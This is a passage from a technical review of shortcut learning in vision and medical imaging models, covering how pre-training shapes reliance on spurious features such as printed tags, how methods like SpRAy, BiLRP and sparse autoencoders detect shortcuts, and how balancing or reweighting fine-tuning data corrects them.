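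The team fine-tuned the models on 248 chest X-rays or 500 CT slices to find lung masses. It altered the images by adding a small printed tag, slightly reducing the noise or slightly increasing it. The changes in noise were too small to notice by eye. In another task, the models learned to find atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, from 400 X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature.

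In each case, the researchers varied the share of positive images that had the feature, from none to all. In the test set, they reversed the pattern by giving the feature to every negative image. A model that relies on the feature will then score healthy patients above sick ones, and its AUC will fall below 0.5.

As the link between the tag and the label grew stronger, the AUC on CT slices with the tag fell from 0.84 to 0.02 for the ImageNet weights and to 0.22 for the RadImageNet weights. With noise removal, it fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet, but only from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet. The two sets of weights performed about equally well on ordinary test images, where the feature still matched the label, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the difference.

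RadImageNet's advantage was smaller for more realistic features. When the feature was the patient's sex, the advantage averaged 0.12 in AUC and was still statistically significant. When the feature was added noise, RadImageNet did better on CT slices, but on X-rays both models relied on the noise to a similar extent. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest this is because RadImageNet contains no X-rays.

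On CT slices, networks that started from random weights deteriorated about as much as those that started from ImageNet weights. ImageNet pre-training therefore seems to have given no protection there, while RadImageNet gave some. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that ImageNet weights are prone to shortcuts. On X-rays, networks that started from random weights looked robust, but mainly because they tended to call every image negative. RadImageNet's protection was limited, since an AUC of 0.22 is much worse than guessing. The X-ray results for lung masses come from 83 test images, of which only about 25 showed a mass.

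### Coarse and fine detail

Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, looked for a reason behind the difference. They focused on spatial frequency. Low frequencies in an image are broad changes from light to dark, and high frequencies are fine detail, including most noise. To summarise how much of each an image X contains, they computed

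PSD(ω) = ∫ |F(X)(ω cos φ, ω sin φ)| dφ, for φ from 0 to 2π

where F is the Fourier transform, which splits the image into wave patterns. A larger ω means finer waves, and the integral adds up the waves of one fineness in all directions φ.

The same formula applies to a model when X is a map of how strongly each pixel affects the loss. The result shows which spatial frequencies, or levels of detail, influence the model most. These were medium and high frequencies for the ImageNet model and low frequencies for the RadImageNet model. Fine-tuning shifted the peaks to somewhat higher frequencies, but each model's overall pattern remained similar to that of the pre-trained model it started from.

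The team then fine-tuned on 375 images from a collection of lung CT scans and 375 from a collection of knee MRI scans. It linked the label to added noise in the CT scans and to noise removal in the MRI scans. Both changes affect mainly medium and high frequencies, where the ImageNet model was already most sensitive. As in the earlier experiments, the ImageNet model learned the shortcut more readily.

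An overlap of this kind could be a coincidence, so the researchers edited the pre-training images and trained new parent models. They flattened the spectrum of RadImageNet, which made fine detail as strong as coarse structure:

I′ = F⁻¹( F(I) / |F(I)| )

They then restored each image's original average brightness and contrast. A model pre-trained on these images became sensitive to high frequencies and learned the shortcut during fine-tuning. In the opposite test, they removed fine detail from ImageNet. The resulting model was about as robust as the original RadImageNet model, and sometimes more so.

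These edits are good evidence that pre-training affects which shortcuts a model learns later, because the researchers changed the pre-training images and observed the effect. The ImageNet edit is harder to interpret than the RadImageNet one because the team also merged ImageNet's 1,000 categories into three, which could itself have affected robustness. They merged the categories because the model could not distinguish similar ones without fine detail. A model that ignores fine detail may also miss small signs of disease, and a hospital that downloads a finished model cannot edit the images used to train it.

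### An attention head that favours the corner

The medical experiments above added most of their cues artificially. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied text that hospitals had printed on real X-rays. Their main network, ViT-Base/16, is a vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It cuts an image into 196 square patches and combines them using 144 components called attention heads. Each head gives every patch a weight that sets how much it contributes to the network's summary of the image.

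Head 10 in layer 8 (L8H10) stood out. On the first X-ray the researchers examined, it gave a weight of 0.346 to a single patch with printed text in the top left corner, compared with 0.005 under an equal split. The researchers then took 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. For each one, they divided the head's average weight on nine patches in the top left corner by its average weight on 36 patches in the centre. They counted an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, which was true of 123 images (62%).

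The first X-ray was an extreme case. Across the affected images, each corner patch received an average weight of 0.0164, so the nine patches together received about 15% of the head's attention. That is roughly three times an equal share, but much less than the 34.6% that Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute to affected images in general.

They then fine-tuned the whole network on X-rays, and 121 of the 123 images stayed affected. Training only the last two layers and the output layer left 122 affected. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that fine-tuning preserves the behaviour and may entrench it, because the share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5% after full fine-tuning. That rise is only two images, since four became affected and two stopped being affected. Over the same training, the average ratio fell by a statistically significant 18%, from 35.6 to 29.2, so the behaviour if anything weakened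 slightly.

Fine-tuning would probably have changed most heads little, whatever they responded to, so it is less surprising that this one survived. The fine-tuning set had only 200 images, and training made 15 passes through it at a learning rate of 0.00002, with lower rates for earlier layers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that fine-tuning did not correct the head because the printed text helped to predict disease. They did not measure the correlation between text and disease, or fine-tune a second model on images without text, which they call the most important next experiment.

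### Whether the head affects the diagnosis

A head can favour the corner without influencing the model's answer, so Muhumuza and Kalenzi set the output of L8H10 to zero in two publicly available X-ray classifiers fine-tuned by other people. In the classifier for five chest findings, this changed 10 of 200 predictions. The rate was almost the same for affected images (4.9%) as for the rest (5.2%). In the pneumonia classifier, it changed only one of 200 predictions.

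Switching off two more heads changed 10.0% of the first classifier's predictions. The effect was again not specific to the affected images, since predictions changed for 9.8% of them and 11.7% of the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that many parts of the network carry the information about the text, so the remaining parts make up for the missing heads.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* makes redundancy plausible.

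In experiments published in 2025, no single layer of a vision model was responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers usually encoded the spurious feature, while later layers lost the useful features.

But the same null result would appear if the predictions never depended on L8H10. The three-head test cannot rule this out, partly because the two extra heads are doubtful choices. Muhumuza and Kalenzi selected them for concentrating on few patches, but neither gave any single patch a weight above 0.1, and the paper does not report how much of their attention went to the corner. A more direct test would be to erase the text and see whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers erased it by filling the area with surrounding texture, but they measured only where the head's attention went. Their results therefore show an unusual pattern of attention, but not that either classifier had a shortcut.

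The pattern may be a general property of vision transformers. Some of these networks concentrate attention on a few background patches with little content, apparently using them to store information about the whole image. Adding spare input slots, called registers, gives the network another place to store that information and reduces the effect. L8H10 could be a related case. Similar heads appeared in two other vision transformers, and L8H10's attention to the corner increased when the researchers covered the text with flat grey.

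Filling the area with realistic texture had the opposite effect, reducing attention to the corner in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by half on average in those images but not in the others. The corner's content therefore affects attention, which counts against a purely generic artifact. Together, the two results suggest that the head responds to contrast in the corner, whether or not it comes from text. Running the same test on a network with registers would help settle the question.

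### Evidence that pre-training matters less

Other experiments suggest that the fine-tuning data often matter more than the starting weights. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found that pre-training helped when a model met something new after training, such as night-time photographs when it had seen only daytime ones. It did not help when the model met familiar things in new combinations, such as cats outdoors when most cats in its training data were indoors.

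According to their theory, if the logistic loss of a linear model has a minimum and training reaches it, the final weights are the same from any starting point in every direction the fine-tuning images cover. Training of real networks often stops long before a minimum, which leaves more room for the starting weights to matter.

To test the idea on deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pre-trained models with models trained from scratch that had similar accuracy on ordinary images. In one test, they gave ImageNet pictures a colour tint that matched the category in training but not in testing. Pre-trained models did no better than models trained from scratch in this test, but did much better when the tint was new and unrelated to the category. The pattern also held for natural changes. Among 55 pre-trained models, the largest gain on a new set of ordinary ImageNet-style photographs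 was 1.8 percentage points, while some gained substantially on sketches.

They found the same limit with hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, CLIP, a large model pre-trained on images and their captions, did little better on the worst group than models trained from scratch. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on just 64 images of women, half of them copies of the other half with the hair colour changed. This gave high overall accuracy and much better worst-group accuracy.

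Those 64 images included no men, so an inherited link between sex and hair colour could have survived fine-tuning, as the link between sex and age did in Salman and colleagues' women-only test. The good result suggests that CLIP had learned little of that link to begin with, so the two studies are compatible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that ordinary pre-training does not stop models from learning shortcuts in the new data, but they did not start from models with a known shortcut, so their results cannot show that inherited shortcuts disappear.

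Pre-training can still be useful alongside a remedy for shortcuts. In a satellite image task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pre-training with retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions. The two methods corrected largely different mistakes, and together they corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether social bias in a CLIP model predicts bias in a system built on it. They chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about images and write captions. They then ran 28 tests of the correlation between bias in the CLIP models and bias in the resulting systems, using several measures and personal attributes such as gender and skin tone. None of the correlations reached the usual threshold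 for significance, and the strongest rank correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

This is weak evidence against inheritance. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the tests could easily miss a moderate relationship. The correlation would also be close to zero if all ten models passed on the same bias to the same degree, because it depends on differences between models. The measurements were also unstable. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures of guitars.

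Ramos and colleagues suggest convergence as an explanation. They froze CLIP and the language model and trained only a small network connecting them. After training, the outputs of the ten connecting networks were more alike than the original CLIP features, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994. They argue that training had adapted every model to the same language model, so their biases could not differ much. Similarly, Wang and Russakovsky had earlier found that bias from pre-training mattered mainly when fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. But because CLIP never changed, the experiment provides little evidence about full fine-tuning of a vision model.

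### Current foundation models

Few studies have directly repeated Salman and colleagues' design on current foundation models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) said that research on bias transfer had focused on language models, and named Salman and colleagues' paper as the only exception. That overlooks Wang and Russakovsky's work, but vision studies are clearly few. Cost may be one reason, since the design requires pre-training the same model twice, with and without the spurious feature.

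Recent medical studies mostly keep the foundation model frozen and look for shortcuts in the new task's data. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung in X-rays where 75% of the positive cases had a chest drain. They compared a fully fine-tuned DenseNet-121 with two frozen medical foundation models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP. The DenseNet scored an AUC of 0.995 when drains matched the diagnosis and 0.23 when they contradicted it. The foundation models did better overall, but still gave overconfident predictions for patients with drains. The foundation models' documentation does not list these X-rays as training data, and the shortcut was present in the new task's data, so nothing indicates that the models inherited it.

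Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, examined MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and reports. They froze its image network and trained 17 small classifiers on the outputs of successive layers. The AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.840 on X-rays with chest drains and 0.812 on those without, and the classifiers' confidence began to differ between the two groups only in the later layers. These differences could reflect features from pre-training or the classifiers' own training, which included X-rays with drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of the five images the team inspected had visible drains but were labelled "no drain".

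Pathology models, which analyse microscope images of tissue, provide clearer evidence of unwanted information from pre-training. The PathoROB benchmark tested 20 such models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that the features in several models were organised more by medical centre than by biology.

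Full fine-tuning can change this if the training objective targets it. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) measured how well clusters in the features of one model, Phikon-v2, matched the medical centre and the presence of cancer spread, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning for robustness lowered the score for the centre from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the score for cancer spread from 0.00 to 0.67. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that robustness across centres improved for every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366 on PathoROB's index.

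Ordinary fine-tuning for a diagnosis has no such objective, so it may not produce the same gains. The review also cautions that a model whose features reveal the hospital does not necessarily use that information in its predictions.

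## Finding a shortcut without the pre-training data

A hospital usually cannot inspect the pre-training images, so it will probably first check the model's accuracy on a validation set, a part of its own data that it keeps out of training. This check can miss an inherited shortcut if no validation image contains the spurious feature, or if the feature is correlated with the diagnosis in the validation set as it was in pre-training.

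A shortcut can't affect the validation score if no validation image has the feature it relies on. Rare features cause a similar problem. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays have a tag, the hospital needs about 300 images for a 95% chance of including at least one tagged image, and far more to estimate an error rate for tagged patients.

A shortcut raises the test score when the test data has the same correlation as the training data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. The networks had an average AUC of 0.92 on held-out photographs with the same pattern, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on photographs with that equal split scored 0.89 on both test sets. A team with only the first test set would have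 chosen the worse networks. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* that cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data, does not help when every part has the same correlation.

### Subgroup error tables

The easiest further check is to tabulate errors by group, as in the invented example of X-rays with a printed word. A team can also group its images by scanner or hospital.

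In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut in a COVID-19 detector without the pre-training data. (The figures here come from the preprint; a journal version followed in 2025.) They trained a linear classifier on frozen features from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. The training set had 272 positive and 168 negative X-rays from a mixed-source collection on GitHub, plus 2,552 negative X-rays from the NIH.

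The classifier reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images. The test set had only 140 X-rays, and the reported percentages imply the following errors.

| Test X-rays | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, GitHub | 70 | 6 |
| No COVID-19, GitHub | 25 | 10 |
| No COVID-19, NIH | 45 | 0 |

On the GitHub images alone, Kauffmann and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 75.2% and a false positive rate of 40%. (The counts in the table give 75.7%, and the preprint does not explain the small discrepancy.) The 40% comes from 25 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. The difference between the two sources is much more certain. If the ten false positives had fallen at random among the 70 negative images, the chance of all ten coming from GitHub would be less than one in 100,000.

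A table like this works only if someone has recorded where the images came from, and it does not show the cause. The NIH images come from one hospital and look alike, while the GitHub images come from many places, so the GitHub negatives might have been harder to classify.

### Adding and removing features

A counterfactual test can establish the cause if the team already suspects a particular feature. For each image x, the team makes one copy T(x) with the feature and another, C(x), with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. The effect of the feature is

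effect = average of s(T(x)) − s(C(x))

where s is the model's score before it becomes a probability. Suppose healthy patients' X-rays have an average score of −3 with a blank patch and −1 with a hospital tag. The effect is +2, enough to raise a typical patient's probability of disease from 5% to 27%. (These numbers are invented.) Probabilities alone can hide an effect of the same size, because a fall in the score from 6 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

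Insertion works even if none of the hospital's images has the feature, since the team can paste a tag from a public dataset. Removing a feature is harder because something has to fill the gap. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of software that recognises AI-generated pictures, warns that an image with a deleted region no longer resembles the training data. The model may then react to the gap itself. The study avoids this by filling the region with pixels from a matching image. The filling matters for X-rays too, since flat grey and realistic texture had opposite effects in Muhumuza and Kalenzi's test.

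Masking has given mixed results on medical images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that covering suspected shortcut regions often preserved or improved accuracy, but that its other effects varied between datasets and models. On tissue images, the shortcut and the useful evidence seemed to overlap, so a mask could not fully separate them.

A cue spread over the whole picture needs a different kind of edit, such as a change in how software prepares the image. Kauffmann and colleagues tried this on PatchCore, which uses a pre-trained network to detect defects in photographs of manufactured goods. They switched to a better resizing method that removes fine noise. PatchCore's F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on average and from 0.89 to 0.64 for toothbrushes.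 A hospital could run a similar test by resizing its X-rays in two ways and comparing the predictions.

### Clustering heat maps with SpRAy

When nobody knows which feature to suspect, heat maps can suggest candidates. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a heat map by dividing a model's score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards, using a rule of the form

R_j = Σ_k ( z_jk / Σ_i z_ik ) · R_k

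Here R_k is the share of the score assigned to neuron k, and z_jk is how much neuron j in the layer below contributed to neuron k. Each neuron passes its share down in proportion to those contributions, and the shares that reach the pixels add up to roughly the original score.

Checking thousands of heat maps by eye takes too long. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to group them first. SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make a heat map for every image in a category, shrinks the maps to a common size and links each map to the ones most like it. It then splits the maps into groups where the links are weakest, and a person inspects a few images from each group. In a well-known example, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of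 horses.

SpRAy suits features that stay in one place, such as a tag in the top left corner, because their heat maps look alike. If the tag's position varies between images, the heat maps may not form a group. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds that SpRAy has no statistical test for the dataset as a whole. The paper's alternative divides every image into the same blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings from three models. A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce differences as large as those observed.

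Chormai and colleagues look for shortcuts inside the network instead. At a chosen layer, they learn several groups of directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, and calculate how much each group contributes to the prediction:

R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc)

The matrix U_k contains the directions in group k, a is the list of neuron activations, and c measures how strongly the output responds to each activation. A group has a high R_k only if its pattern is present in the image and affects the output. Training selects the directions that matter most to the prediction, so it should leave out patterns the network doesn't use.

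They tested the method on an ImageNet network that used Chinese watermarks to recognise cartons. One of its four groups of directions separated images with the watermark from the others with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. To confirm that the watermark mattered, they added it to a quarter of the pictures of other objects, such as crates and envelopes. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%, and subtracting the suspect group's contribution recovered 3.6 percentage points. The comparison covers only one category in one network, so it's weak evidence that one method is generally better.

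Both methods need images that contain the spurious feature. Chormai and colleagues inspected training images because those were more likely than validation images to contain the watermark. A hospital without the pre-training images would have to use outside collections, preferably from many hospitals and scanners.

### Comparing pairs of images with BiLRP

LRP and SpRAy explain the answers of a finished classifier. BiLRP explains the features of the pre-trained model, so a team can use it before training a classifier or even choosing a task. It starts with the similarity of two images x and x′, defined as the dot product of their features:

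y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′)

where Φ_k(x) is the kth feature of image x. Two images are similar if they have high values on the same features. BiLRP divides that similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image:

BiLRP(y) = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

For each feature, the method makes one LRP map per image. It then multiplies every value in the first map by every value in the second (written ⊗) and adds up the results over all features.

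Suppose a model has a single feature, with a value of 3 for one X-ray and 4 for another. In the first X-ray, LRP assigns 2 of the 3 to a printed tag and 1 to the lungs. In the second, it assigns 3 of the 4 to the tag and 1 to the lungs.

| | Tag in the second X-ray (3) | Lungs in the second X-ray (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tag in the first X-ray (2)** | 6 | 2 |
| **Lungs in the first X-ray (1)** | 3 | 1 |

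The four entries add up to the total similarity, 3 × 4 = 12. Half of it comes from the pair of tags and only a twelfth from the pair of lungs. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so the software combines pixels into patches and draws lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most to the similarity.

### What PubMedCLIP had learned

Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP on pairs of X-rays with the same diagnosis. PubMedCLIP produced similar features for pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients largely because both images had printed text or similar annotations. The type and position of these marks also differed between the two collections. When the researchers plotted the features in two dimensions, the X-rays grouped by source more clearly than by diagnosis.

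LRP maps of the linear classifier suggested how this led to false positives. The classifier used marks in the upper right corner, which were typical of the NIH images, as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub X-rays had different marks, so without that evidence the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

The classifier learned the link between the marks and COVID-19 from its own training data, but it could have inherited features in which text is prominent. PubMedCLIP is derived from CLIP, which also responds strongly to text, so this tendency may predate the medical training. However, radiology captions could also have contributed to it, and the study has no model without the tendency for comparison.

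The researchers also tested CLIP directly, by training a linear classifier to sort 400 ImageNet test pictures into eight kinds of truck. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. The researchers then inserted a similar logo into every test picture. CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, or 18 fewer correct pictures. "Garbage truck" accounted for 55% of its mistakes on the altered pictures, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Two models pre-trained without text, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, classified at most one fewer picture correctly.

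To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Feature maps removed | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

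Removing five maps restored accuracy to 85.0%, but removing twenty also damaged useful features. The main results use the five-map version, which has the best scores in the table, so they may be slightly optimistic. The preprint demonstrates the repair only on trucks. It doesn't show that removing text-sensitive maps from PubMedCLIP would reduce the false positives on X-rays, where small printed letters and fine anatomical detail may share the same early filters.

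Results from a third task, sorting 16 kinds of fish, are harder to interpret. BiLRP indicated that CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people holding the fish. On pictures with people, reweighted so that the kinds of fish counted more equally, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. However, SimCLR did just as badly on pictures without people (78.4%), so people cannot fully explain its lower score. The pattern of errors is better evidence. On pictures with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors were fish mistaken for one of the six kinds that most often appear with people, compared with 55% for a network trained with labels.

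### Sparse autoencoders in medical models

A single neuron in a foundation model may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the model's features as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. If h is the original list of features, the autoencoder computes a sparse list z and rebuilds h as

ĥ = Σ_i z_i · d_i

where each d_i is a learned direction. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while allowing only a few entries of z to be active at once. Each entry then often corresponds to something a person can recognise. To look for shortcuts, a team views the images with the highest value for each entry and notes any entry that seems to detect a tag or a scanner.

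With frozen features, the team can also calculate how much a classifier uses that entry. If the last layer has weights w, entry i adds z_i · (w·d_i) to the score. An entry for a hospital tag has little effect on this classifier's score if w·d_i is close to zero.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, applied the technique to BiomedParse, a medical model, and DINOv3, a general one, using 909,873 CT and MRI slices from ten institutions. They chose the 100 most consistent entries for each model, and a vision-language model described each entry from sample images and their recorded details. In a second run, the vision-language model picked the right description from five options for 83 of DINOv3's entries and 70 of BiomedParse's, compared with 20 expected by chance for each. The entries captured the type of scan,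 the viewing plane, anatomy and patient demographics.

The experiment did not look for shortcuts, and its way of choosing entries could miss them. Wesp and colleagues counted an entry as consistent if its top images showed the same organs. A hospital tag can appear on scans of any organ, so an entry that detected it would rank low. The rebuilt features also accounted for at most 94% of the variation in BiomedParse's features and 84% in DINOv3's, so a shortcut could lie in the remainder.

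Other studies search for shortcuts explicitly. Pahde and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, report finding both planted and natural artifacts in four medical datasets, using convolutional networks and vision transformers. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automatically chose spurious entries in a sparse autoencoder for CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. When they trained the classifier not to rely on those entries, it reached the highest worst-group accuracy possible in their test. That result measures the search and the remedy together, so it does not show how many spurious entries the search would miss in ordinary use.

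### Highlighted regions and actual reliance

Clark and colleagues question whether heat maps can find shortcuts at all. They compared the networks trained on unevenly distributed watermarks with networks trained on balanced watermarks or none. If heat maps reveal what a network has learned, the watermark should stand out mainly in the first group's maps. The team made maps with five methods, including two versions of LRP, and measured the average importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image.

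The watermarked area received about twice the average importance in every group, including networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the training watermarks were uneven or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. When the researchers reversed the colour scale so that dark pixels had high values, one version of LRP gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the pictures contained the same information.

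This is a serious problem for SpRAy, because a conspicuous tag could produce a distinct cluster of heat maps even if the model didn't use it. A network may also use a watermark legitimately. In the balanced case, it could use the watermark's pixels to infer what the picture looks like underneath, and removing that ability might make the network less accurate.

The study tested one standard type of convolutional network with default settings for the heat maps. It also discarded the sign of each pixel's importance, which distinguishes evidence for a dog from evidence against one. Some other results suggest that maps do partly depend on the model. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On test images without the square, the peak of one kind of heat map, Grad-CAM, still fell in that corner 92%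 of the time. The square's brightness cannot explain this, because the square wasn't there. The peak of a simpler kind of map fell there only 56% of the time.

Kauffmann and colleagues' truck experiment allows a similar comparison. The logo was equally conspicuous in every model's input, but BiLRP highlighted it for CLIP and not for SimCLR or Barlow Twins. In the insertion test, adding the logo likewise reduced CLIP's accuracy but hardly affected that of the other two.

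An intervention of this kind can answer Clark and colleagues' objection because it measures a change in the prediction. In their own experiment, a fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 exposed a shortcut that the heat maps could barely distinguish from harmless watermarks. For PubMedCLIP, the evidence consists of heat maps, clusters of features and a subgroup table with 25 critical images. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report the corresponding insertion test for X-rays, which would swap the printed marks between NIH and GitHub images and count how many diagnoses change.

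## Changing the training data

Once a team knows which feature is spurious, the most direct remedy is to change the fine-tuning images. The team can balance the feature across the labels, give more weight to images that break the pattern, remove the feature, or add pairs of images that differ in only one respect. All four methods can stop a model from learning a new shortcut during fine-tuning, but removing the feature may have no effect on a shortcut the model already has.

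### How each change affects the gradient

The two-input model with a lesion and a hospital tag shows why. Labels are +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. With half squared loss, the average gradient for the tag weight w2 is

gradient = q·w2 − c·(1 − w1)

where w1 is the lesion weight, q is the share of images with a tag, and c is the average of label × tag over all images. Each training step subtracts a multiple of this gradient. The part q·w2 therefore shrinks the tag weight. The part c·(1 − w1) increases it while tags tend to match labels and the lesion weight is below 1.

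Balancing makes c zero, so the tag weight can only shrink. Partial balancing helps too. Suppose every image has a tag, training starts from the inherited weights of 0.4 and 1.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. Halving the tag weight takes 203 steps if 99% of the tags match the label, 21 if 90% match, 9 if 70% match and 7 if 50% match. Real lesions are often faint, so a model trained on partly balanced data would probably keep some reliance on the tag no matter how long it trained.

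Reweighting multiplies each image's contribution to the gradient by a chosen number. This can also bring c to zero and needs no new images, but it makes training noisier. In the invented table of 1,000 patients, 20 pneumonia patients lack the printed word and 20 healthy patients have it. Giving all four groups the same total weight gives each of those 40 images a weight of 12.5. The weighted set is about as informative as 150 equally weighted images. If a group is empty, as in some of the COVID-19 data, reweighting cannot help.

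Cropping, masking and inpainting (filling an area to match its surroundings) make both q and c zero, so the tag weight stays at 1.2, as it did with untagged images. A hospital can still benefit if it removes the tag from every image it later gives the model, because the weight has no effect when the tag is absent.

A pair of images can show the same patient once with hospital A's tag and once with hospital B's. Because the lesion terms cancel within each pair, the two gradients for the tag weight w2 average to exactly w2, whatever the diagnosis. In ordinary balanced data, these terms cancel only on average, so a small batch can still push the tag weight the wrong way.

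### Correcting bias with fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) ran the most detailed tests of balancing on pre-trained vision models. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without an attribute whom the model labels as having it.

Researchers first trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, and three control models to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 pictures to detect 11 other attributes. The model pre-trained on gender was more biased than any of the controls for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags, but not for the other seven attributes.

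The gender-trained parent had learned to recognise sex, but it had not been trained to associate eye bags with being male. It probably passed on a strong feature for sex, which the fine-tuning data then linked to the attribute. The regression results fit this explanation. Inheritance was more likely when the attribute was more strongly correlated with sex in the new data (an effect of 2.19, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 3.85) and when it was harder to recognise than sex (1.30, from 0.27 to 2.34). The intervals are wide because the analysis had only 22 observations.

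More fine-tuning data reduced the difference between the parents. The difference disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. A network trained from scratch was less biased than either, but much less accurate when data were scarce.

But more data did not always help. In an appendix, Wang and Russakovsky split COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, by how strongly the objects in each image were tied to gender. On the more skewed half, the difference between a gender-trained parent and a control grew when they increased the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images. They suspect that training did not remove the shortcut because it was still too useful. Without enough counterexamples, more data reinforces the shortcut.

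To test a correction, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned five ResNet-50 networks, one from random weights and four from publicly available pre-trained weights. In the test set for eye bags, 20% of the people with eye bags were women. They kept the test set fixed and varied that percentage in the fine-tuning data, either by selecting different images or by reweighting the existing ones. The table gives the results for MoCo, a model with contrastive pre-training. The gap is the false positive rate for men minus the rate for women.

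| Women among training images with eye bags | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Going from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths without lowering AUC. Reweighting helped less, as expected when a few images have to represent many. Some of the fall in AUC at 40% may have come from losing the shortcut, which still raised scores on the test set because that set kept the original skew.

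With only 128 images, the mixture had to change more to have the same effect. The trends on COCO were less regular but still encouraging. A model pre-trained on photographs of places detected chairs with an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of 0.024. Raising women's share of the pictures with chairs from 20% to 40% reduced the gap to 0.002 and left the AUC unchanged.

Wang and Russakovsky show that a good mixture exists, but they use the test results to find it. A hospital would need a separate validation set, with sex or scanner recorded, to find its own. The correction experiments also lack a matched parent without the bias, so they cannot separate inherited bias from bias learned in fine-tuning. Part of the fall from 0.46 to 0.27 must come from giving the model a weaker correlation to learn.

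### Groups that pre-training missed

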